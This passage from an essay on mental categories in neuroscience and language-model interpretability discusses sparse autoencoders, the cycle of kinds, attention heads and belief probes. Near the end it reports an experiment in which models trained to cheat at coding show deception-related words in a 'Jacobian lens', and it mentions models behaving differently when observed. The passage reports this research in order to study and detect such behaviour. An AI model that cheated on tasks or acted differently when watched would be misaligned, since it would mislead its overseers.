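The datasets limit that advantage. Researchers had built them to test capabilities they could already name, and the clustering can only group features by how they respond to these texts. If the datasets contain no flattery, the clustering cannot produce a parcel for flattery, and it may group two features that would respond differently to flattery. The 3% threshold also removes features for anything rare.

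The formula for choosing $k$ favours familiar categories more directly, because descriptions account for 60% of the score. Suppose dividing the features into 400 groups isolated a process that people have no word for. The language model would probably describe it vaguely, or in the same terms as a neighbouring group, and either fault would lower the score. A method meant to discover unfamiliar categories should not penalise them for being hard to describe.

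The evidence linking parcels to capabilities is partly circular. Sun and colleagues decided which parcels support a capability, such as causal reasoning, by combining how active each parcel was on the relevant datasets, how much steering it changed the probability of correct answers, and how similar its description was to the capability's. They then tested the links by showing that suppressing the linked parcels lowered the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated ones. This was a weak test because a similar effect had helped to select the parcels.

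The four-level hierarchy draws the most on human categories. The researchers based its levels (perception, representation, abstraction and application) partly on Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals that teachers use. They report that parcels at each level have descriptions more similar to that level's description than to those of the other levels. But they had already used similarity of description to help link the parcels to capabilities, and had sorted the capabilities into levels partly by their meaning.

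In a separate experiment that avoided this circularity, researchers trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Practice at looking up single facts improved the models' ability to combine two facts. This supports the modest claim that one skill helps with another, but it doesn't show that a model's abilities fall into four levels. The experiment also did not test the application level.

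### Why sparse autoencoder features are not unique

NeuroCogMap also depends on the features being sensible things to cluster. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether an autoencoder's features are the basic units of a model's activity. Such units would be unique (there is only one correct set), complete (none is missing) and atomic (none can be divided further).

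"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" reports a test of whether an autoencoder's set of features is complete. The test used eight autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and added single features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. Some features made the reconstruction of GPT-2's activations more accurate, so the smaller autoencoder had been missing information. Others made it less accurate because they duplicated what the smaller autoencoder already represented.

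"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether features are atomic by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. The second autoencoder broke a feature for "Einstein" down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Larger autoencoders were especially likely to contain such composite features.

The penalty on activity causes this. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six features, one for each colour and shape, while a large one might learn nine, one for each combination. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular unit directions, and a blue square adds one unit along each. Two separate features reconstruct this perfectly with a total activity of 2. A single "blue square" feature of unit length, pointing halfway between them,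 does so too, with an activity of only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Training therefore favours the combined feature, even if the model itself handles colour and shape separately.

This matters when deciding whether to split or merge mental categories. Finding separate features for "flattering a professor" and "flattering a poet" in a large autoencoder isn't evidence that the model has two mechanisms for flattery, and finding one "flattery" feature in a small autoencoder doesn't show that the model has only one. Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of autoencoder size is subjective, and advise researchers to try several sizes and use whichever suits the task.

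### What stays the same across training runs

Two autoencoders of the same size, trained on the same data, can also learn substantially different features because their weights started from different random numbers. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and varied only the *seed* that sets those numbers. They counted two features as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7, and calculated how often each feature in one autoencoder reappeared in the other 95.

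On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared in either almost all of them or almost none, and the first group was larger.

Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction of GPT-2's activations and its next-token predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable features. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. Automatically written explanations mentioned substrings (fragments of words) for 39% of unstable features but only 11% of stable ones.

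Yet the unstable features together occupied much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. The autoencoders differed in how they divided up that part. Suppose, for example, that one run produces features along $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and another produces them along $\frac{1}{3}(2,2,-1)$, $\frac{1}{3}(2,-1,2)$ and $\frac{1}{3}(-1,2,2)$. The highest cosine similarity between a feature in one run and a feature in the other is 0.67, so by the 0.7 rule none of them reappears, even though both sets span the same three-dimensional space. Rotated factors in factor analysis differ in a similar way.

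In GPT-2 the shared region was far larger. By one measure of dimensionality, the unstable features filled roughly 60% of the available space and the stable ones 80%. Two regions that large would overlap considerably by chance, so better evidence for a shared region is that the main directions of the unstable features in one run described the unstable features of other runs almost as well as their own.

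A researcher who finds a "deception" feature can therefore check whether it reappears when the autoencoder is trained with other seeds. If it does not, the region around it may still be worth studying, but the name should not be based on that one direction. Even a feature that reappears may not be a basic unit. All 96 autoencoders had the same size, training data and limit on active features, so a combination like "blue square" could reappear as a single feature in every one of them.

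Hu and colleagues suggest that stability may lie at a higher level than single features. They cite evidence that a circuit's procedure can stay relatively consistent during training and across model sizes while the components that carry it out change. Parcels might be stable in a similar way if features that divide up the same region tend to fall into the same parcel. Sun and colleagues checked their clustering under 16 combinations of settings, but used ready-made autoencoders and did not vary the seed. Repeating the clustering with autoencoders of other sizes and from other seeds would show whether the 270 parcels reflect the model itself or depend on the autoencoder used to describe it.

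## Whether mechanisms can decide which categories are right

A group of features can be stable across seeds without being a mental category. Many neuroscientists and philosophers use mechanisms as a further test. A *mechanism* is a set of parts whose organised interactions turn an input into an output. On this view, two capacities belong to the same kind if and only if the same kind of mechanism produces both. Researchers applied this rule when they divided memory after studying the patient H.M., and others apply it when they ask whether flattery and agreement share a cause inside a language model.

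The rule is attractive because behaviour can mislead. Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, answered sums correctly by watching for slight, unconscious reactions in the person asking. His answers alone would have put him in the same category as a schoolchild. In *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*, Francken, Slors and Craver (2022) use this case to explain why people look inside a system before they classify what it does. They argue that nobody can derive categories from mechanisms alone, because deciding what counts as one mechanism already requires a view about the categories.

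### The cycle of kinds

Francken and colleagues describe three problems, which they collectively call the *cycle of kinds* because the solution to each depends on the others. Their main example is response inhibition, the ability to hold back an action one has started to prepare.

The *operationalization problem* is to establish which tasks measure which capacity. In the stop-signal task, a person presses a key when a face appears, for example, unless a stop signal follows. Researchers model this as a race between a process that leads to the key press and another that cancels it. Suppose someone needs 500 milliseconds to press the key and 200 to stop. If the signal comes 250 milliseconds after the face, they will stop in time, since $250 + 200 = 450$, which is less than 500. If it comes after 350, they will fail. Researchers cannot observe the stopping time, so they vary the delay, count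 the failures and estimate it from the results. The estimate depends on the race model, including its assumption that the two processes run independently. In 2020 Patrick Bissett and colleagues reported severe violations of independence in such tasks.

In the Simon task, a person presses a left or right key according to a feature of a shape, such as its colour, and ignores the shape's position. People respond more slowly when the shape appears on the side opposite the correct key, presumably because they start to respond on the shape's side and have to stop themselves. Many researchers also count this as response inhibition, but it could also be classed as decision making or response selection. Similar results on the two tasks would be reassuring only if we had already decided that both measure the same capacity.

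On the mechanistic view, researchers should look at the brain. A meta-analysis by Rodriguez Nieto (2022) found different patterns of brain activity for response inhibition and for *interference control*, under which psychologists often classify the Simon task. This difference looks like a reason to split the category that includes both.

The *abstraction problem* is how to decide how different two mechanisms must be to justify splitting a category. No two brains match cell for cell, nor does one brain at two moments, so anyone who groups mechanisms has to ignore some differences. Described coarsely, the stop-signal and Simon tasks both require a person to suppress a movement they have begun to prepare. Described in more detail, the stop-signal task requires them to cancel the movement on command, while the Simon task requires them to replace it with another. Both descriptions fit the brain,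 but only the more detailed one justifies splitting the category. The difference will matter to a researcher who wants to explain cancelling on command, but may not matter to one who wants to explain holding back in general. The choice of description therefore depends on what response inhibition is supposed to be, which is the question the brain data were meant to settle.

The *boundary problem* concerns where a mechanism ends. An electromagnet attracts nothing without electricity, but the power supply could count either as part of the magnet or as a background condition. In the stop-signal task, a person has to notice the signal before they can cancel the movement. If noticing it is part of the mechanism, the Simon task, which has no stop signal, must use a different mechanism, but if noticing it is a background condition, the two tasks may share one. Imaging researchers usually draw the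 line by subtraction, for instance by comparing trials with and without a stop signal. But to choose that comparison, they need to know which parts of the task belong to response inhibition, which is the operationalization problem again.

### Why the circle is not vicious

Francken and colleagues do not conclude that research on categories is hopeless. The reasoning would be viciously circular if researchers always returned to the same question with the same tasks, but they can return with better tasks.

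One of their examples concerns how people use expectations to make sense of a noisy image. Researchers had proposed two ways this could work. Higher areas of the brain might suppress expected signals, leaving only the surprising ones, or they might sharpen expected signals so that these prevail over alternatives. At a coarse level these are the same mechanism, since both use predictions to clean up an image. In 2012 Peter Kok and colleagues designed a new task in which sounds led people to expect particular striped patterns. The results favoured sharpening, and this settled, for the time being, which description to use.

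The history of temperature followed a similar course. People started from the feeling of heat, without knowing what property of an object they were sensing, and had no independent way to check a thermometer. They still improved their instruments, their concept and their theory of heat by using each to correct the others. Francken and colleagues expect neuroscience to progress gradually in the same way, and would judge its progress by whether predictions improve and whether tasks, capacities and mechanisms come to fit together without being forced.

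They also acknowledge that researchers could settle on a set of categories that fits together well but is much worse than another set nobody has considered. A good fit is therefore evidence for a category, but weaker evidence than if researchers had compared many alternatives.

### What brain data can show about a label

Others give evidence from the brain more weight in deciding which categories are right. The standard example is a study by Agatha Lenartowicz and colleagues, who tried to tell constructs related to cognitive control apart by brain activity. Figdor (2011) explains in *Semantics and Metaphysics in Informatics* that they chose the terms by text mining and that "response selection" was the easiest to distinguish. The researchers concluded that it probably names a real process, while terms that were harder to distinguish may name functions "manifest only in the minds of cognitive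 scientists".

Figdor accepts the result but rejects this conclusion. If activity does not predict a label, scientists may be using the label for a mix of different tasks. Suppose half the studies of "task switching" involve one real process and half involve another. A region is active in 80% of the first half and 20% of the second, so it is active in 50% of all studies with the label. If it is also active in 50% of studies with other labels, a classifier cannot use its activity to predict the label, even though both processes exist and its activity distinguishes them well.

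There is some evidence that this happens. In the Wisconsin card-sorting task, people must work out a sorting rule from feedback and notice when it changes. Rodriguez Nieto found that activity in this task overlapped, on both sides of the brain, with the network for updating working memory. Other tasks also classed as switching, such as changing between stated rules, did not show this pattern. A category that includes both kinds of task could easily do badly in a test like Lenartowicz's.

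Figdor therefore wants scientists to standardise their tasks first. A biology database would be useless if it used "cat" for cats, for all mammals and for Siamese cats only. She thinks the names of psychological tasks are used about as loosely. In her view, the success of "response selection" was partly luck, but it suggests a good place to start.

### Pluralism and real kinds

If the right description of a mechanism depends on what one wants to explain, several sets of categories may be right. A doctor who wants to predict the course of Alzheimer's disease, for example, may need different categories of memory from a scientist who studies how memories form. Francken and colleagues call this view principled pluralism and find it unobjectionable, and the philosophers Joseph McCaffrey and Jessey Wright argued for pluralism about cognitive ontology in 2022.

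Pluralists of this sort still think that categories must fit the causes at work in the world, though more than one set of categories can do so. Francken and colleagues endorse the philosopher Richard Boyd's rule of splitting a kind whenever a difference within it matters for prediction. The rule also counts against distinctions that don't improve prediction, since they only make a theory longer.

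Khalidi is more of a realist. He thinks causal links hold a kind together, which would explain why results from different tasks sometimes agree. But he does not require each cognitive kind to match one kind of neural mechanism. In 2017 he argued that psychological and neural categories can cut across each other, using episodic memory as his example. If two brain mechanisms were found to support episodic memory, he would not split the category for that reason alone.

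In practice, Khalidi and the pluralists would often keep the same categories. They would disagree about a category that is useful for one purpose but whose members have no common cause. "Nondeclarative memory", a convenient name for the kinds of memory that amnesia spares, may be an example.

### Sorting tasks before naming capacities

*How to build a cognitive ontology* proposes a more practical response, grouping behaviour first and naming capacities afterwards. It illustrates the method with a simplified, hypothetical analysis of working memory.

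1. Collect the tasks that published papers use to study working memory. The example has five: n-back, card sorting, repeating digits forwards, repeating them backwards, and *delayed match to sample*, in which a person sees an item and has to recognise it after a pause.
2. Group the tasks separately by several criteria. The example uses their history in the literature, the brain activity they produce, and experts' ratings of how similar they are.
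3. Combine the groupings, giving more weight to the criteria that matter most for the purpose at hand.
4. Test the combined grouping in the setting where people will use it.
5. Name the groups. In the example, repeating digits forwards and delayed matching become "working memory maintenance", and the other three tasks become "working memory manipulation".

The method doesn't rely on evidence from the brain alone, so the cycle of kinds is less of a problem for it. It also avoids treating every task as a separate capacity. But the result can depend on how the criteria are weighted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the similarity between repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards is 0.9 by history, 0.3 by brain activity and 0.4 by expert opinion, and that tasks are grouped together if their average similarity is above 0.5. With equal weights, the average is 0.53, so the two tasks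 are grouped together. If history counts for 20% and the other two criteria for 40% each, the average is 0.46, so they are separated.

A pluralist can accept this, since different purposes call for different weights. But the method then relies heavily on the fourth step, because only a test in use could show that someone had chosen the weights badly. The proposal leaves the details of both weighting and testing to future research. It also starts by collecting whatever scientists have called a working memory task, so the old term limits which behaviour can be sorted. A task that belongs with n-back but has always gone by another name would be left out.

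The proposal also includes three objections to realists such as Khalidi. The first is that they make a strong assumption about how the mind relates to the brain. The second is that they will meet the problems of the cycle if they look for common causes in the brain. The third is that a single correct grouping is incompatible with pluralism, but this will not persuade a realist, who has no reason to accept pluralism. The second objection is better, although it counts against a realist only if the common causes are neural mechanisms.

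### A Kantian with a brain scanner

In *The Legend of Hermann the Cognitive Neuroscientist*, Gessell doubts that evidence can settle which categories are right at all. The story is about Hermann, a neuroscientist who secretly believes that Immanuel Kant got psychology right in the 1780s. Hermann scans people while they reflect on propositions and finds the brain regions responsible for Kant's faculty of judgment, then finds neural correlates for the rest of Kant's system. When his colleagues demand behavioural evidence, he provides that too. They cannot fault his methods, which are the same as theirs, and they realise that they might have been Kantians if the history of psychology had gone differently.

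Hermann is a harder case than Poldrack's phrenologists, who had only brain scans. Gessell argues that evidence gathered within a set of concepts does not support the set itself, because people can describe human behaviour in many ways and the brain will show some activity for all of them. Scans might help researchers choose between two terms in one scheme, but not between entire schemes. He does not think clustering avoids the problem, because researchers still name the results with old terms. For example, they use "auditory" and "control" for networks that an algorithm found in recordings of people at rest.

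Gessell concludes that scientists should be *instrumentalists* about mental categories, choosing the most useful ones without supposing that they are true. He points to a personality test developed in China that includes a factor called "Interpersonal Relatedness", which covers harmony, face and relationships of mutual obligation. This factor does not reduce to the standard Western ones. He suggests that there may be no fact about whether such traits exist.

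Burnston reaches a related position by a different argument. He thinks that terms for cognitive functions help researchers notice differences between tasks that might affect how the brain processes information, but that this processing, not the terms, explains behaviour.

The story of Hermann is more persuasive about correlations, which are easy to find, than about dissociations. The division of memory into declarative and nondeclarative correctly predicted that people with amnesia would learn new motor skills normally. Someone who divided memory arbitrarily could still find brain activity for each part, but would have no reason to expect this result. Gessell could stipulate that Hermann's Kantian system predicts it equally well, but then that system would need a distinction that supports the same prediction as the one between declarative and nondeclarative memory, and the two schemes would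 differ less than their vocabularies suggest.

### Which heads produce in-context learning?

Language models offer a good test of the cycle because researchers can examine their mechanisms directly. *In-context learning* is a model's ability to learn a task from its prompt, without changes to its weights. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a good model continues with "slow". Researchers have attributed this ability to two types of attention head.

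An *induction head* finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in a text, the head helps the model follow "Harry" with "Potter". A *function vector head* carries a compact representation of the task, such as giving a word's opposite. When researchers average the outputs of such heads over many prompts and add the result to the model's activations, the model often does the task without useful examples.

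The case for induction heads came first. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts text late in a passage than text early in it. A model's *loss* on a token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. If $p$ is 0.10 at the 50th token and 0.14 at the 500th, the loss falls by about 0.34, from 2.30 to 1.97. Disabling induction heads in small models reduced this drop.

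*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* points out that, oddly, disabling most other heads seemed to increase in-context learning by this measure. Some tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge of language or from the earlier text. When disabling heads weakens the general knowledge, predicting these tokens depends more on the earlier text, and the score goes up.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two types of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head on both functions. For induction, they fed the model a random sequence of tokens twice and measured how much attention the head paid to the token it ought to copy. For function vectors, they gave the model examples with shuffled answers, so that the prompt no longer revealed the task, and then replaced the head's output with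 its average output on correct examples. The score is the resulting gain in the probability of the right answer:

$S = P(y \mid \text{shuffled examples, head's output replaced}) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled examples})$

They then disabled heads of each type by replacing the heads' outputs with an average instead of zeros. Besides the difference in loss, they measured *few-shot accuracy*, the share of correct answers after ten examples, on 19 tasks they had not used to score the heads.

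| Measure of in-context learning | Heads whose loss does more damage |
|---|---|
| Few-shot accuracy | Function vector heads, by a wider margin in larger models |
| Difference in loss between early and late tokens | Induction heads in models above 345 million parameters, by a narrower margin in larger ones |

Anyone who asks which mechanism produces in-context learning therefore has to say which measure of it they mean. This operationalization problem remains even with perfect access to the model.

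The boundary between induction heads and function vector heads is also hard to draw. Yin and Steinhardt scored heads for each type and counted the top 2% on each score as belonging to that type, or about 20 of the 1,024 heads in one of their larger models. In seven of the models, no head belonged to both types. Yet a typical function vector head also had a higher induction score than about 90% of all heads. When the researchers disabled the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they disabled random heads. When they repeated this but spared the top function vector heads, accuracy in models above a billion parameters fell about as much as it did with random heads. Earlier teams may have attributed to induction heads an effect that came from heads performing both functions.

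The training history of the heads makes it hard to choose a level of abstraction. In one family of models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many function vector heads started with high induction scores that later declined, while no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that induction is a simpler, early version of the later mechanism. They also consider whether function vector heads combine induction with something else, but heads with little sign of induction also matter for few-shot accuracy, which counts against this explanation. Someone studying how the ability develops might reasonably treat the two as stages of one mechanism, while someone who wants to disable the ability in a finished model should treat them as separate mechanisms.

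The confusion over "in-context learning" still led to progress, because researchers found that two measures of it depended on different attention heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore recommend keeping the term for learning from examples and calling the other measure "token-loss difference". Few-shot accuracy, which measures learning from examples, is itself an average over varied tasks, so researchers may have to divide the term again.

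### Beliefs, inside and out

Researchers at least agree on how to measure in-context learning. Belief is harder to measure, and philosophers disagree about whether to look for it inside a model or in its behavior.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers need to identify a model's *propositional attitudes*, which are states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough, because the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active both in a plan to kill humans and in a rule against it. Knowing the proposition is not enough either, because a model that represents that a group is often refused loans might be describing an injustice or pursuing it as a goal.

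His long-term aim is *thought logging*, a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the record might include the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and the resulting goal of making that move. To decide what an internal state represents, he draws on two principles from the philosophy of mind. One is based on information (what the state correlates with) and the other on use (what the state causes).

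Existing methods achieve parts of this. Researchers trained a model on the board game Othello and used probes to read the positions of the pieces from its activations. When they changed the activations to represent a white piece in place of a black one, the model made moves suited to the altered board, so it was using the information. In another experiment, researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people to fly to Rome to see the Eiffel Tower, but did not name it when prompted with "Rome has a tower called". Chalmers doubts that such a fragile representation is a robust belief. He also notes that sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts rather than propositions. Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders come closer to a log, but a sentence in one of their descriptions could still describe a belief, a supposition or somebody else's opinion.

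Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object to the usual way of looking for beliefs inside models. Researchers list what a belief should do, such as being generally accurate, fitting with other beliefs, applying across subjects and guiding behaviour, and then look for an internal state that meets these criteria. But other states could meet them too. For example, a lawyer may *accept* that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Acceptance also guides behaviour and has to be fairly consistent, but it varies with what is practically at stake, while belief should follow the evidence and stay the same across settings. Friedman and Duede argue that a probe trained on true and false sentences cannot distinguish acceptance from belief.

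Friedman and Duede give a similar argument about intentions. A model writing a rhyming couplet may settle on "hat" as its last word while "cat" still influences the line. The philosopher Iwan Williams took this as a sign that the model lacks the commitment that intentions involve. They reply that people also keep a plan B in mind and choose actions that leave it open. The same finding can count for or against an intention, depending on what one thinks an intention is.

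They follow a 2017 paper by John Krakauer and colleagues, who argued that neuroscientists should study behaviour in natural settings before they interpret circuits. For example, some fish sense their surroundings with weak electric fields. Scientists had studied the brains of these fish using signals that covered the whole body. After watching the fish hunt, they realised that prey produces much more local signals, while broad ones mostly come from other fish. Tests with local signals revealed a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments would have missed.

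Friedman and Duede want researchers to study models in the same way, by varying the prompt, the available tools, the length of the conversation and the training. They cite an experiment in which Jiayi Geng and colleagues asked models for opinions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and then had them act, for instance by choosing disposable or reusable cutlery. After the models debated the question or read about it, their stated opinions and their actions often shifted. A developer can use that result without knowing whether the models believe anything.

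The two sides are closer than this suggests. Chalmers includes behaviour in his definition of the project, and Friedman and Duede say that internal mechanisms are worth studying. The cycle of kinds shows what each side would need from the other.

Chalmers faces all three problems. To train a probe for beliefs, researchers need examples where they already know what the model believes, and they rarely have these outside artificial settings such as board games. He also has to choose a level of abstraction, and to avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, he allows *generalized* attitudes, a category broad enough to include a thermostat's goal of reaching 70 degrees. Goals are easy to find in a language model at that level, but researchers learn much less from them about how the model will behave. Finally, many philosophers think that what a belief is about depends partly on the believer's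 surroundings, so a thought about water is about whatever fills the local rivers. A researcher who agrees has to decide how much of the world outside the model to include, which is a version of the boundary problem. Chalmers suggests including the environment when researchers know the relevant facts, and otherwise relying on the part of the content that depends only on the model.

Starting from behaviour does not avoid the operationalization problem, and belief is just as hard to distinguish from acceptance there. The models in Geng's experiment may have changed their beliefs, or they may have accepted whatever the conversation seemed to call for. Friedman and Duede reply that the result is useful either way. It is useful for predicting behaviour in similar conversations, but it doesn't settle which category the behaviour belongs to, and so how far the prediction should extend. Similarly,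 Clever Hans's good record in one setting did not reveal what he would do when nobody present knew the answer. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that a model may also behave differently when it detects an observer.

Their distinction suggests an experiment that would use both approaches. Researchers could ask a model whether a bridge is safe, varying the inspection reports they give it and, separately, what depends on its answer, such as whether a lorry is about to cross.

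| What the researchers change | If the state is a belief | If the state is an acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence about the bridge | It should change | It may change |
| The cost of a wrong answer | It should stay the same | It should change |

A model's answer could become more cautious under higher stakes even if its belief stayed the same, so the answer alone would not show whether the belief had changed. Researchers could use a probe on the activations to check whether some internal state changes with the evidence but not with the stakes, and could steer the model to test whether it uses that state when it answers. If the state also changed with the stakes, "belief" would be a poor name for it, even if the probe separated true statements from false ones well.

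## Differences between models and brains that affect the comparison

The bridge experiment would be nearly impossible with a person. Researchers would have to record the person's whole brain, erase their memory of the conversation, and ask again with one inspection report changed. With a language model, researchers can record every activation and rerun the conversation on an exact copy. Sun and colleagues count this as an advantage unavailable in biology. Other differences between models and brains are less helpful, and some affect whether a category from neuroscience makes sense for a model.

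### Full access to a microprocessor

Being able to record every part of a system is not enough to understand it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip from the Apple I and Commodore 64 that engineers understand completely. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed every connection, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it and record all 3,510 transistors at once. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours.

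Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time in a simulated microprocessor and checked whether each of three games still started. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 each stopped one or two. Some stopped only one game, so a careless researcher could conclude that a transistor was specialised for Donkey Kong. One transistor that stops only Donkey Kong and another that stops only Space Invaders would even form a double dissociation. Yet no part of the chip is specialised for either game. The transistors belong to circuits for simple operations, such as adding two numbers, which the games use in different ways.

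Other methods found real patterns that were just as easy to misread.

| Method | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Relating each transistor's switching to the brightness of the last pixel | Some transistors responded strongly to particular brightness levels | None of the five examples shown was directly related to brightness |
| Averaging activity within regions | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | They were by-products of the computation |
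| Testing whether one region's past activity predicts another's | The registers, which hold numbers, influence the accumulator, which holds results | True, but in Pitfall the method missed the influence in the other direction |
| Reducing all the activity to six components | Some components followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | The signals were real but explained little about how the chip computes |

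Like everyday mental categories, the games describe behaviour well without corresponding to parts. Sycophancy in a language model could be similar. If removing a component stops a model from flattering people, that component might do something much more general, such as tracking what the user has said.

Jonas and Kording thought the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, but they only had the games. Researchers who study language models can come much closer to this by writing thousands of prompts that differ in only one respect. Full access therefore helps researchers revise categories much more when they use it to isolate a function than when they only record more of the same behaviour.

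The chip is an imperfect stand-in for a brain or a model because people designed it and it has little of the redundancy that lets a transformer compensate for a lost attention head. Jonas and Kording accept that brains and chips differ greatly but see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains. They advise testing methods first on systems where the answer is known.

Unlimited recordings also let researchers train more elaborate probes, which can mislead them. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) describes an extreme case in which developers attach a language model to an image-recognition network and train it to write captions. The language model is in effect a very powerful probe, but its success does not mean that the image network already represented captions.

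### Concepts learned from human text

Unlike a rat that freezes at a tone, a language model has learned from an enormous amount of text in which people describe fear, hide it and pretend to feel it. The model needs some representation of the concept to predict what they will write next. Sofroniew and colleagues presume that models also represent hunger, fatigue and physical discomfort. Nobody would conclude from a "hunger" direction that a model was hungry. A "fear" or "deceit" direction is no better evidence that a model is afraid or deceitful, although people are more likely to interpret it that way.

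Training on human text also makes it harder to test the categories. Neuroscientists worried that they were forcing everyday words onto a brain organised in some other way. A language model has learned how people use those words, so a researcher who finds separate directions for fear and anxiety in its activations may only be detecting a distinction the model learned from English.

Better evidence of a state would be a concept that is active when nothing in the text calls for it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such concepts in Anthropic's models with a tool they call the *Jacobian lens*. It estimates how a small change in the activations at layer $\ell$ affects the model's final activations, averaged over a thousand texts:

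$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\dfrac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation vector at token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the vector after the last layer at token $t'$, which is either $t$ or a later token. Multiplying an activation vector by $J_\ell$ and converting the result into a score for each token gives a list of words the model is disposed to produce, whether or not it ever does.

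Researchers compared a normal model with three versions of a misaligned one. The first version had trained on invented documents about ways to cheat at coding tasks. The second had also practised coding and learned to cheat, and the third had then received safety training that only partly worked. Each model got 40 ordinary coding requests, such as writing a function to check credit card numbers. The researchers made each response begin with "I" and counted words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" among the lens's top ten. They found almost none for the normal model and many for all three misaligned versions.

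The requests did not mention deceit, so the appearance of these words is better evidence of a state than a vector that responds to stories about liars. But the words were already common in the version trained only on documents about cheating. That version may have learned that the assistant is a character who cheats, which is different from intending to deceive anyone in the current conversation. The words became more common after the model learned to cheat and less common after safety training, so they partly tracked its behaviour. A stronger test would remove the directions for these words and check whether the model cheats less.

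Gurnee and colleagues also found something close to the "mineness" that Williams looked for. When Claude played a character such as a demon or a poet, the lens often showed "fictional" and "disclaimer" at the start of its turn. These words did not appear this way when Claude answered as itself, or in the *base model*, the version that had not yet learned to act as an assistant. Claude therefore seems to represent some responses as departures from its usual character. But these words only label a role, and their absence does not show that an emotion is Claude's own.

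### Human words for model parts

The lens can describe activations only with tokens in the model's vocabulary. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues point out in *Consciousness and cognitive access in LLMs* that the lens has separate directions for "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien", but may have none for "sheepdog", which can take more than one token. The model's own categories could be quite different, for instance separating a dog that does something from a dog that something happens to.

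In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) warn that people who describe circuits can build their own assumptions into the description and then mistake them for discoveries. Their example is Anthropic's account of how Claude completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, in which features for Texas and for naming a capital combine to produce "Austin". To get such a simple account, the researchers had to sort many features into groups by hand and name them. Pafla and colleagues call these groupings and names *ontological scaffolds*. They also note that Anthropic's method gave interpretable results for only about 35% of prompts.

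The complaint is fair about the names, but Anthropic's researchers also intervened on the groups to test the groups' effects. If they had put the wrong features under "Texas", changing that group would probably not have had the predicted effect. A successful intervention still does not show that the group is a natural unit, since a somewhat larger or smaller group might have worked as well.

Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that a model's internal parts, including its layers and attention heads, do not correspond neatly to constructs like working memory. They connect this with *multiple realizability*, the principle that different mechanisms can produce the same capacity. A model may answer as a person would but compute the answer differently.

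Price and Friston found that constructs also fit brain regions poorly, so this problem is not unique to models. But the brain at least offers some anatomical clues. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) think that evolution favoured special cells with long connections for sharing information across the brain. In Claude, the directions that seem to share information run through the same units as everything else, so researchers have to find them from their effects and can't start by looking for an unusual kind of cell.

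### Memory in context, weights and files

A person can refer to a remark from an hour ago only if they stored it, but a language model can often reread the remark in its *context*, the text it processes to produce the next token. Dehaene and Naccache note that even distant tokens remain available to the model's attention mechanism. They also say the model lacks episodic memory, since a conversation does not change its long-term connections. Some AI systems make up for this by saving notes in external files and loading them into the context later.

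The familiar divisions of memory therefore fall in different places.

| What is needed | In a person | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| A number from ten seconds ago | Working memory | Context |
| A remark from an hour ago | Episodic memory | Context, if the conversation still fits |
| A remark from last week | Episodic memory | A saved file, or nothing |
| The capital of France | Semantic memory | Weights, or context if the prompt mentions it |

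H.M. could repeat six digits but could not remember eating lunch. A model could do both kinds of task within one conversation by reading its context, but in a new conversation without saved notes it could recall neither the digits nor the earlier events. H.M.'s pattern of results, which did so much to divide human memory, has no obvious counterpart in models, and the more useful division is between context and weights. A test of "episodic memory" in a long conversation measures how well the model finds things in its context. Asking the same questions in a new conversation a week later mostly tests whether the developer has given the model somewhere to keep notes.

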